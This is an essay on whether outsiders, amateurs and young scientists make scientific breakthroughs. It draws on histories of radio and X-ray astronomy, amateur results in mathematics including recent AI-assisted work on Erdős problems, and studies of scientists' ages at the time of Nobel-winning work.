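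David Edge and Michael Mulkay described the origins of British radio astronomy in *Astronomy Transformed* (1976). Edge had himself trained as a radio astronomer at Cambridge. The early British groups consisted mainly of physicists who had experience with radar but knew little astronomy when they began. Optical astronomers had no comparable skill with receivers and aerials, which helps explain why they did not start the field.

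Edge and Mulkay did not find a Kuhnian revolution. Radio astronomy did not grow out of a crisis in optical astronomy, and optical astronomers mostly cooperated with the newcomers once there were radio sources to identify. The discovery of quasars, the extremely bright and distant centres of certain galaxies, depended on both groups. Radio astronomers located the source 3C 273 precisely in 1962, and then Maarten Schmidt, an optical astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, used the spectrum of its light to work out how far away it was.

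Mulkay concluded that science often grows by branching, when researchers move into an unoccupied area without having to overthrow anyone. These cases are therefore weaker support for Kuhn, whose claim was about people who replace a paradigm. Radio astronomers replaced very little at first. They added a new way of observing the sky, and they were qualified to do so because they had a skill that astronomers lacked. Such histories are good evidence that outsiders bring useful methods, but they give little reason to think that ignorance of a field's rules helps.

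### Innovators in X-ray astronomy

X-ray astronomy began much as radio astronomy did, and it is the one new field in which researchers compared marginal scientists with their colleagues to see who innovated. The earth's atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space, so observers had to send instruments above it. In June 1962 a group led by Riccardo Giacconi, a physicist at the company American Science and Engineering, launched a rocket to look for X-rays from the moon. It detected a strong source far outside the solar system, in the constellation Scorpius. Giacconi and his colleague Bruno Rossi, who had urged the company to take up X-ray astronomy, had both trained in the study of cosmic rays.

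Others soon followed. The historian Richard Hirsh's account of the field, *Glimpsing an invisible universe*, has a chapter titled "Migrants and money". The pairing is a useful warning that new funding alone can bring outsiders into a field and so lead to discoveries by outsiders.

The recruits were also young. Most of the American scientists behind the early growth of radio and X-ray astronomy had recently received their doctorates, and older astronomers were less likely than younger ones to start work in either area. This does not mean that the young entrants did better work than the older ones.

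In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), Hirsh and the sociologist Thomas Gieryn examined whether marginal scientists had an advantage in X-ray astronomy. Earlier writers had attributed this supposed advantage to what Gieryn and Hirsh called "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories", which lets people attack problems that specialists think impossible or dull. According to the history of Robert Park's concept of the marginal man, Gieryn and Hirsh found no such advantage.

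The comparison avoids the base-rate error, but it includes only people who had already joined X-ray astronomy. It can show whether the more marginal people in the field innovated more often, but not whether a physicist was more likely than an optical astronomer to help start the field, because it leaves out those who never joined. Nearly all the founders had come from elsewhere, so the insiders in the comparison were mostly recent arrivals too.

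When innovators are few, a study can also find no significant difference even if marginality gives people a substantial advantage. Suppose a field has 150 marginal scientists, 15 of whom innovate, and 150 others, 10 of whom do. The rates are 10% and 6.7%, so the marginal scientists are one and a half times as likely to innovate. But the difference of 3.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.2, so the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 3 points to an advantage of nearly 10.

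*Social Studies of Science* printed two replies to the 1983 article in 1984. Simonton, the psychologist who had rated scientists' eminence, reanalysed the results in a two-page letter called *Is the marginality effect all that marginal?* The title suggests he thought Gieryn and Hirsh had dismissed the effect too quickly. Roger Handberg objected to their indicators of marginality. Gieryn and Hirsh answered both in *Marginalia*. The exchange took up only four pages, and a quarter of a century later Jeppesen and Lakhani still described the measurement of marginality as a matter of debate.

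Handberg's objection is the more serious of the two, because better statistics cannot make up for a poor indicator. There is no reason to expect technical and social marginality to have the same effect. A physicist at a leading university who moves into astronomy brings a new method and has the money to use it, while an astronomer at a small college has little of either. If the first innovates more than average and the second less, an index that counts both as marginal may show no effect, even though each kind of marginality has one.

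But the objection applies at least as strongly to the studies that Gieryn and Hirsh were criticizing. Those studies also called scientists marginal for assorted reasons, and most of them had no comparison group. Anyone who rejects the result from X-ray astronomy because of its indicators should also reject most of the earlier results that linked marginality to innovation. The 1983 study therefore still challenges the broad claim that being marginal in any of several ways makes a scientist more likely to innovate. It leaves open the narrower claim that people who bring a suitable method from another field have an advantage, because its design could not refute that claim.

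### From a useful method to an accepted one

Many cases illustrate that narrower claim. Harman and Dietrich, in the introduction to a collection of essays on outsiders in biology, describe how mathematicians reshaped ecology and population biology with mathematical tools, and how linguists used their training to investigate cognition. Such cases can establish a mechanism, which a statistical association cannot do, because a historian can often show from letters, notebooks and apparatus that a technique existed in one field, that a particular person carried it to another, and that the result depended on it. For example, Ryle's early discoveries would have been impossible without radar receivers.

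The same evidence can show why useful methods fail to spread. In *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle*, Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza (2017) point out that the position that frees outsiders from a field's conventions also deprives them of credibility with its members. They studied John Harrison, the clockmaker who spent some fifty years on the longitude problem, and concluded that the reception of his clocks depended on three things. The first was his persistence. The second was the mix of people who judged him, because the Board of Longitude included naval officers and politicians as well as astronomers, and these groups were not equally attached to an astronomical solution. The third was a shock from outside, such as the 1707 wreck of a naval squadron off the Isles of Scilly, which killed 2,000 men and made the problem urgent.

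Academic positions and equipment also helped the founders of the new fields. Wundt had a university chair, and Ryle and Lovell came out of the war with equipment as well as experience. Jansky had neither a post in astronomy nor an employer interested in the stars, and his discovery had little effect for years. When a field neglects an outsider's work, the idea may have been poor, or it may have been good but gone unnoticed by anyone in a position to develop it. Researchers can only distinguish the two by studying the history of the case closely.

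Such histories can't give a rate of success, however many are collected, because most of the failures are missing. Cattani and colleagues state that their account of Harrison illustrates their argument and does not test it. The founders' success is also weak evidence about how people who arrive later will do. In 1945, when radio astronomy had almost no literature of its own, Ryle could enter it without knowing much astronomy and become a leading radio astronomer. A physicist who joined his group twenty years later had two decades of radio astronomy to learn.

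## Amateurs and outsiders in research mathematics

If amateurs fail in other sciences mainly because they lack equipment and standing, they should do comparatively well in mathematics. Mathematicians can often work with pen and paper or an ordinary computer, while radio astronomers needed receivers. A proof is also right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a well-stated conjecture specifies in advance what would settle it. John Harrison, by contrast, needed officials willing to test his clocks at sea.

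Reputation still matters in one respect, because a specialist may need weeks to check a long proof and must decide whose proofs deserve the time.

### Two tilings and a colouring

Marjorie Rice was a Californian homemaker whose mathematical education ended at high school. In 1975 she read a magazine column by Martin Gardner about which convex pentagons can tile the plane, covering it with identical copies that leave no gaps and don't overlap. Regular pentagons can't, because their 108° angles don't fit together around a point, but some irregular ones can. The mathematician Richard Kershner had announced in 1968 that there were exactly eight types, but he didn't publish a proof that his list was complete. Richard James, a programmer, read the column and found a ninth.

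Working at home, Rice began looking for more types. She invented her own notation to record which angles had to add up to 360° and which sides had to match, and worked through the combinations. By the end of 1977 she had found four new types. Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician at Moravian College in Pennsylvania, checked them and told other mathematicians about them. Rice did not show that the list was complete, and others found a fourteenth type in 1985 and a fifteenth in 2015. In 2017 Michaël Rao announced a computer-assisted proof that there are no more.

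David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, solved a more famous tiling problem. Mathematicians had long wanted a single shape that tiles the plane but only in patterns that never repeat. Roger Penrose had done this with two shapes in the 1970s. In November 2022, while experimenting with shapes on his computer, Smith noticed a 13-sided one, later known as the hat, that seemed to have this property. He cut copies out of card, failed to find a repeating pattern, and wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo.

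Kaplan used his own software to build much larger patches of hats. To prove that no tiling by hats repeats, he and Smith brought in Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician who specialized in tilings, and Joseph Myers, a software developer with a doctorate in combinatorics. One of their proofs shows that hats must group into clusters of four kinds, which group into larger clusters of the same four kinds, and so on without end. If a tiling repeated, it would look the same after a shift of some fixed distance. That shift would have to move clusters onto other clusters at every level, which is impossible for clusters far larger than the shift. Smith's three collaborators did most of the work of proving that the shape he had found never produces a repeating tiling.

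Aubrey de Grey, best known for his research on ageing, needed less help. He worked on the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 de Grey made the first progress on the lower limit in more than sixty years.

Finding a finite set of points that can't be coloured with four colours is enough to rule out four. De Grey built his from two smaller sets. In the first, any four-colouring gives the same colour to three points of some small hexagon. In the second, the central hexagon can never have three points of the same colour. Attaching a copy of the second set to every hexagon in the first therefore makes four-colouring impossible. The combined set had 20,425 points, which he cut to 1,581, and he used a computer to check the steps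 that were too long to do by hand. Other people confirmed the result by computer within days and then found smaller examples. The answer is now known to be five, six or seven (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). De Grey was an amateur in mathematics, but he had a degree in computer science and had worked as a programmer, which was useful training for this problem.

### Heegner and Zhang

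Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar in Berlin, published a proof in 1952 of a conjecture that went back to Gauss. Every whole number greater than 1 factorizes into primes in only one way, but this can fail in a larger number system. With √−5 included, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). In modern terms, Gauss conjectured that factorization stays unique for exactly nine systems of this type, the last of which uses √−163. By 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had shown that there could be at most one more.

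Heegner ruled out the tenth. Using the theory of modular functions, he showed that in the difficult case each such system would produce a whole-number solution of

*y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1).

This equation has only six solutions, and they all correspond to systems already on Gauss's list. But Heegner's paper was hard to follow and relied on parts of an older textbook that readers thought were unproved, so most specialists assumed it had a serious gap. Alan Baker and Harold Stark published accepted proofs in the late 1960s. Stark then went back to Heegner's argument and showed in 1969, four years after Heegner's death, that the gap was minor and easy to fill.

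Yitang Zhang also worked without much recognition, and people often describe him as an outsider. He had a doctorate in mathematics from Purdue University, but he couldn't find an academic job for years and worked for a time in a sandwich shop before becoming a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire. In 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, the first such proof for any fixed distance. He extended a method developed by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım that had come very close to giving such a result. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, accepted the paper within about five weeks.

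Zhang's case is evidence that mathematicians will accept a proof from someone with little standing, but not that training is unnecessary, since he had the same training as the specialists. The comparison with Heegner suggests that a proof's acceptance depends more on how easy it is to check than on how well known its author is. Both men wrote long technical proofs, but Zhang's referees knew his methods and could follow how he had used them.

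### What the successes have in common

Rice, Smith and de Grey each found an explicit object, either a shape or a set of points. They could understand the question without years of study and search for the object by trial and error, two of them with a computer. Specialists then checked or completed the work. De Grey proved his own theorem, but Rice and Smith did not prove the general statements that make such discoveries part of a theory.

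This pattern arises partly because people more readily believe results that are easy to check. Anyone can draw copies of one of Rice's pentagons and see that they fit together, and a computer can test whether four colours suffice for de Grey's points. Heegner's argument couldn't be checked so quickly, and specialists neglected it for some fifteen years. Other amateurs may have written correct proofs that nobody read, in which case the famous examples would make amateurs look more dependent on constructions than they are. I doubt there are many such proofs, because the methods used in most areas of modern mathematics are hard to learn alone.

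None of these amateurs founded a new theory. They answered well-known questions, and their answers fitted into existing mathematics. Heegner came closest, though he was an expert without an academic post. Later number theorists built an important method on the special points he constructed, now called Heegner points.

Better examples come from the nineteenth century. Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher who had studied theology and languages at university, published much of what became linear algebra in 1844. George Boole, a largely self-taught schoolmaster, founded the algebra of logic in 1847. Both men changed how mathematicians worked, as Kuhn would expect of newcomers. But there was far less mathematics to learn in the 1840s, so the burden of knowledge explains equally well why such cases have become rare. Grassmann also went almost unread for decades. His proofs could be sound without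 giving anyone a reason to adopt his subject, so mathematics is a much better test of whether amateurs can solve problems than of whether they can start paradigms.

### Failed proofs and the cost of reading them

The best-documented failures are attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Paul Wolfskehl, a German physician who had studied mathematics, left 100,000 marks for the first person to prove it. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in 1908 and received 621 attempts in the first year. Three or four a month were still arriving in the 1970s, and according to F. Schlichting, who dealt with them, most used only methods taught in school. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, collected the prize in 1997 for a proof that relied on some of the most advanced number theory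 of its time.

Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, is said to have answered the letters with printed cards, on which his students filled in the page and line of the first mistake. If each of the first year's 621 attempts took two hours to refute, one person would have needed 31 working weeks to refute them all. The Paris Academy of Sciences had faced the same difficulty in 1775, when it stopped examining attempts to square the circle.

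If a submission takes *c* hours to check and a fraction *p* of submissions are correct, readers spend *c*/*p* hours for each correct result. When one in a thousand is correct and each takes two hours, that is 2,000 hours. If a computer can do the check in a minute, finding a correct result takes about 17 hours of computing and hardly any of a specialist's time. This is a practical reason why a field may welcome amateurs' constructions while ignoring their proofs.

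We can't estimate the success rate of amateurs in general from the Wolfskehl record. A large cash prize attracted many people to a problem that school mathematics could not solve, and they would presumably have done better on an easier one. We can't calculate Rice's chances either, because nobody knows how many of Gardner's readers looked for new pentagons and found none.

### Amateurs with AI systems

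Since late 2025, people without jobs in mathematics have been giving open problems to AI systems. Most have chosen from the more than one thousand problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, often in scattered papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these problems on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how strangers began collaborating on the site after Bloom added a comment section in August 2025. Wouter van Doorn, who worked for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, objected to a step, and van Doorn persuaded him that it was correct.

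The first AI successes came mostly from searching the literature. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke, both professional mathematicians, reported finding published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved, and they presented these as rediscoveries. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, was less careful. In October 2025 he announced a breakthrough on an Erdős problem, then deleted his post because the system had drawn on an existing solution, according to Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*. Scientific American reported that by early 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mainly by finding old papers. Semafor's summary of that report, *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), mentioned at least two cases in which AI had produced an original and valid proof.

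Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing his studies, believed they had the first solution of an open Erdős problem by a language model alone. Barreto posted it on Christmas morning 2025. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question, Problem 333, in a 1977 paper. Something similar happened with Problem 397, which Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, identifies as a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

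Their next result has held up better. By 4 January 2026 Price and Barreto had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto then used another AI system, Aristotle, to check the logic formally. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He also judged the result new as far as anyone knew, though people found similar results with similar proofs. Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to Problem 659, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026).

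Price's most important result concerns Problem 1196, which is about primitive sets. In a primitive set, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, no number divides another. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are larger than *x*, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Jared Lichtman, a specialist at Stanford University, had proved an upper bound of about 1.399 but could not improve it.

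Price told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle afternoon. A commenter copied his prompt into the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, Price told the model not to search the internet and asked for a complete proof or disproof with creative elements, but he made no mathematical suggestions. The model ran for 80 minutes.

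The proof uses random chains of divisors. If *q* divides *n* and is a power of a prime *p*, a chain moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, for example, it moves to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. Each number in a chain divides the one before, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. The chances of reaching the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. With suitably weighted starting points, the chance of reaching a member *a* is roughly 1/(*a* log *a*), and the conjecture follows.

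Price could not check the output himself. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it might be important and alerted specialists. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it, and in May they published *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) with Price, Barreto and four others. They credit the initial proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro and the final proofs to the human authors. The same method settled a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of another that specialists had regarded as a unifying statement for the area. It also gave a shorter proof of a theorem from Lichtman's doctoral thesis.

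Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves, and that there seemed to be "some kind of mental block". This is good evidence that experts can become fixed on familiar methods. It does little to show that amateurs escape the block, because Price did not see a better method himself. He chose the problem, wrote the prompt and passed on the answer. The result did not depend on him in particular, since Alexeev and colleagues mention that Arb Research also generated several proofs of the theorem with GPT-5.4.

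Amateurs did contribute persistence and a willingness to try obscure problems. Price had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each answer, and repeated this until the solution looked workable. He and Barreto also found that GPT-5.2 did worse when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates with public models had produced most of the new results, ahead of companies with stronger internal models. That changed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

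It is unclear how often such attempts fail. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. Studies by companies give some idea of the rate. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had tried 700 problems and found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported resolving nine of 353. Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine statements belonged to only seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of them. They also gave five AI systems 68 harder problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Amateurs choose different problems and can keep trying for longer, but they probably have many unreported failures too.

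AI systems have also made failed proofs much easier to write. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check the output now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before publication, rose from 26,646 in September 2025 to 40,363 a year later, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. These figures include professionals as well as amateurs. In response, arXiv has limited each user to two papers a month.

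Formal proofs could reduce the work of checking, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new. For example, a correct formal proof of Problem 333 would still have come 48 years after the problem was first solved. Specialists also want to understand why a result is true. RMF24 reports that Goodman-Strauss, who helped prove Smith's discovery, cited a recent paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but read like a makeshift draft.

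## Age and years in the field at the time of breakthrough work

Kuhn's sentence is about people who are either very young or very new to a field, but most statistics on scientific careers concern only the young. Reference works give dates of birth, while few records show when, for example, a physicist began to work on biology.

### Three ways to count experience

Researchers can measure a scientist's age, years since first publication, or years in a particular field. For someone who trains in one field and stays there, the three rise together. When Werner Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics in 1925, he was 23, had been publishing for about three years and was new to atomic physics. John Hopfield was 48 when he published his model of memory in 1982. He had written physics papers for more than twenty years but had worked in neuroscience for only a few.

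Kuhn's claim concerns age and time in the field. Databases most easily record years since first publication, but this is only a proxy for either, and a poor one when people switch fields. It would class Hopfield as a veteran even though he was new to the field. A study showing that revolutionary scientists were mostly middle-aged would count against Kuhn's claim about youth, but he could still be right about newcomers like Hopfield.

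### The ages of Nobel laureates

The most thorough study of age is *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, by the economists Jones and Weinberg (2011). They used biographies and histories to date the work behind 525 Nobel Prizes awarded up to 2008 (182 in physics, 153 in chemistry and 190 in medicine). The table gives laureates' mean age when they did that work.

| Field | Whole period | Work before 1905 | Work after 1985 | Rise in years |
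|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Physicists were the youngest over the whole period, as their reputation suggests, but the oldest in the most recent work. Changes over time within fields explained about 12% of the variation in age, and fixed differences between fields explained only 2.5%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so field and date together predict an individual laureate's age poorly.

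Prize-winning work by very young scientists has almost disappeared. Laureates under 30 did about a fifth of the prize-winning work before 1905, and laureates under 40 did 60% to 69% of it, depending on the field. By 2000, the share done before 30 was close to zero in all three fields. The share done before 40 had fallen to 19% in physics and was approaching zero in chemistry.

Some of the rise may come from how the prize is awarded. The Nobel committees very rarely honour the dead, and laureates in *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* waited about 17 years on average for recognition, so a scientist who made a discovery at 65 might die before receiving the prize. This probably affected the earliest laureates most, because anyone honoured for work from the 1870s had to live until at least 1901 and so was likely to have done it young. It can't be the whole explanation, because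 Jones and Weinberg found similar shifts in physics when they used sources other than the Nobel Prize.

Discoverers may also be older because scientists in general have grown older. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* shows that the share of American PhD scientists and engineers aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993 to just under 40% in 2019, mostly because the share of those over 55 grew. As a profession ages, its average discoverer gets older even if the chance of making a discovery at any given age stays the same.

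Jones (2010) examined this possibility in *Age and Great Invention*, using data on Nobel laureates and great inventors. The two groups had nearly the same spread of ages, according to *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Only 7% of the achievements came by age 26, Einstein's age in 1905, and 14% came after 50. The mean age rose by five or six years over the century, less than the rises in the table, partly because Jones estimated a steady trend while the table compares the two ends of the period.

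In a 2005 draft of the paper, Jones fitted a statistical model that allowed for two explanations, an ageing workforce and changes in how productive people were at each age. The data gave considerable support to the second. Innovators at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at the beginning. They did not make up for the late start by producing more after middle age, and the delay closely followed the rising age at which people received doctorates. The burden-of-knowledge argument predicts this pattern.

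### Physics while quantum mechanics was forming

For a few decades physics moved in the opposite direction, toward younger ages. The share of prize-winning work that physicists did by age 30 peaked at 31% in about 1923, and the share done by 40 reached 78% in about 1934. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable rise. Historians usually date the formation of quantum mechanics to between 1900 and 1927. Heisenberg did not seem unusually young to his colleagues, since Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

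This fits Kuhn's view that young people are less committed to the old rules, and quantum mechanics was one of his main examples of a revolution. But Jones and Weinberg offer two explanations that do not depend on that view.

One possible explanation for the fall in age is that physics became more theoretical. Theorists need less accumulated knowledge of experiments and did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than other laureates, on average. The share of physics prizes given for theoretical work peaked at 46% in about 1933. This can explain only a small part of the change. If physics had gone from no theoretical prizes to 46%, the mean age would have fallen by only about two years (0.46 × 4.4). Jones and Weinberg also found the same fall and later rise in age among theorists alone and among experimentalists alone.

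Their other explanation, which Weinberg gave in his 2011 interview, is that physicists had come to need less of the older knowledge. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but within two years he had developed matrix mechanics. To measure this more generally, Jones and Weinberg calculated the average age of the works cited by each field's 100 most-cited papers each year, and compared it with the average for other sciences. Physicists' preference for recent work was strongest in about 1935. The shift also appeared within individual physicists' careers, so established researchers had turned to the newer literature too.

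The dates slightly favour this explanation over Kuhn's. If young physicists did well because they weren't committed to classical rules, as Kuhn's explanation holds, their advantage should have been greatest during the crisis, before the new theory took shape in 1925–1927. If they did well because there was less to learn, the advantage should have lasted until a new literature built up. The peak for work done by the age of 40 came several years after the crisis, which fits the second explanation better, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1924 to 1944. The interval for work done by 30 runs from 1905 to 1942 and is consistent with either explanation.

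Some leading figures of the revolution were not especially young. Max Planck was 42 when he introduced quanta in 1900, and Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his wave equation. There is also no obvious dip in the medical data for molecular biology, which transformed much of biology from the 1950s, although prizes in medicine cover so many specialties that a revolution in one might not affect the average. Jones and Weinberg suggest that such dips could help identify scientific revolutions, but there is only one clear example so far, and they caution that they have not shown what caused it.

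### Young scientists in a growing profession

Wray, a philosopher of science, thinks the common beliefs about young scientists are mistaken about discovery. He counts scientists as young up to 35, middle-aged from 36 to 45 and old after that. He concedes that young scientists made a disproportionate number of the significant discoveries between 1700 and 1960, but he estimates that they were also about 45% of working scientists. The number of scientists was doubling every 15 years, so recent entrants always made up a large part of the profession.

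We can check this estimate with a simple model. Suppose that everyone works from 25 to 65 and that the number of entrants doubles every *d* years. The share of scientists who are in the first *k* years of a 40-year career is then

(1 − 2^(−*k*/*d*)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−40/*d*)).

With *d* = 15 and *k* = 11, which covers ages 25 to 35, the share is 47%, close to Wray's figure. In a profession that wasn't growing, it would be 28%. A historian who assumed an even spread of ages would therefore expect young scientists to make 28% of the discoveries. On finding that they made nearly half, the historian would conclude that youth was an advantage, when the difference came entirely from the profession's growth.

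Wray tested Kuhn's claim most directly in *Is Science Really a Young Man's Game?* (2003). He looked up the ages of 24 revolutionary scientists whom Kuhn had named, and concluded that middle-aged scientists had started more revolutions than young ones in proportion to their numbers. Because the list was Kuhn's, nobody can accuse Wray of choosing the wrong revolutionaries, but 24 is a small sample. Middle-aged scientists are 26% of the profession in the model above, so if age made no difference, we would expect about six of them among the 24, and chance alone could easily produce anything from two to ten.

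In *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields* (2004), Wray looked at a new field, where young scientists might have better opportunities. He studied significant discoveries from the first 22 years of bacteriology and again found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share. He argues that scientists need money, equipment and colleagues to make major discoveries, and that they get these by working their way to the centre of a research community.

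But everyone in a field's early years is fairly new to it. A 40-year-old bacteriologist in the field's fifth year could have spent at most five years in bacteriology as a recognized field, whatever he had done before. Wray's result is therefore evidence against the idea that young people do most of the important work in new fields, but it is compatible with Kuhn's remark about people new to a field. It also fits Ben-David's account of bacteriology, in which the founders needed time to master another occupation first.

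Wray's individual examples have the same limitation. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays at 50, after a career in physics, so he was neither young nor new to the field. Pasteur is harder to classify. He made many of his contributions to bacteriology between 55 and 58, and although he had trained as a chemist, he had by then studied microbes for about twenty years.

### Why the most productive years look the most creative

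Even with a correct count of scientists, breakthroughs may peak at a certain age because scientists publish more then, not because they have better ideas. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues separated these explanations in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and identified each one's most-cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication.

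Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first. Sinatra and colleagues then randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, leaving the publication dates unchanged. The shuffled careers had the same early peak as the real ones, whereas shuffling should have removed the peak if physicists' early papers tended to be their best. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they published.

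For example, a physicist might write 30 papers in her first decade of work, 20 in her second and 10 in her third. If each paper is equally likely to be her best, there is a 50% chance that her best paper comes from the first decade and a 17% chance that it comes from the third. Someone who collected the best papers of many such physicists would conclude that creativity fades with experience, even though each early paper was no more likely to succeed than each later one.

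Nobel Prize-winning work can come early or late in a career. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Differences between people were much larger than changes within a career. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as

*c* = *Qp*,

where *p* is the project's potential, which varies by luck, and *Q* is the author's lasting ability to turn projects into cited papers. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, *Q* was statistically indistinguishable between the first and second halves of the career in 95% of cases. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that experience steadily improves or steadily dulls a researcher's ideas.

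Sinatra and colleagues' results are less of a problem for Kuhn, because an ordinary physicist's most-cited paper is seldom a breakthrough. Only 5% of the physicists in the study had a paper with 200 or more citations after ten years. The sample also leaves out people who quit early, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge. The main results counted papers in physics journals, so they could not show what happened to physicists who left for biology. The results also don't contradict the rising ages of Nobel laureates. If people start publishing later, their best papers will come at a later age even if those papers are still scattered at random through their careers.

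A study of biomedicine conflicts more directly with Sinatra and colleagues' results. Irving's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* reports an analysis of millions of papers in which researchers' impact fell by half to two-thirds over their careers. Sinatra and colleagues compared each physicist's papers with one another, so they can't have missed such a fall just because weaker researchers tend to stop publishing and leave a stronger group of older authors. The results may differ because Sinatra and colleagues required a long, steady record, which may have excluded people whose work declined and who then gave up research.

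### Who takes up a new idea

Planck's principle, which people often cite alongside the youth of revolutionaries, is about who accepts new ideas and doesn't address who invents them. Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a generation grows up familiar with it. Darwin was 50 when he published *On the Origin of Species*, so his theory would still have been an older man's work even if only young biologists had believed it.

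Younger British scientists were not much quicker than older ones to accept evolution after Darwin published the *Origin* in 1859. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined Planck's principle in 1978 by tracing when these scientists accepted the theory. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Among the great majority who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so.

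Peter Messeri found an even less expected pattern in a 1988 study of how 96 North American earth scientists responded to plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates. Until the mid-1960s, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. Those who adopted it by 1963 had been in their careers an average of 19 years longer than those who had not. The gap closed and then reversed only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, as younger scientists converted faster.

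Messeri's explanation is that supporting a controversial theory can damage a scientist's career, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, young scientists adopt it faster because they have less invested in the old one. Similarly, in the chemical revolution, the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory in the 1770s were middle-aged men close to him, and young scientists converted in greater numbers only after 1785. But all these theories were accepted, and nobody has counted the senior scientists who risked their reputations on theories that failed.

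Willingness to try new ideas in everyday research seems to decline with age. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya examined nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946. They searched titles and abstracts for common words and short phrases and dated each idea by when its phrase first appeared (*Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, Physics Today, 2015). A paper that used a recent phrase counted as trying a new idea. Younger authors wrote more such papers.

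That headline is slightly too strong, because researchers who use a new phrase have usually taken the idea from somebody else. The measure also covers thousands of useful techniques that changed no paradigm. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author, typically in mid-career according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, were the most likely to use newer ideas. In biomedicine the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so it is hard to know which of them chose the new idea.

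### Time in the field

There is very little evidence on how long people had worked in a field before making a breakthrough in it. None of the main age studies described above gives the distribution of years in the field for people who switched fields, or compares it with that of their colleagues. Kuhn's claim about people "very new to the field" therefore rests mostly on individual cases.

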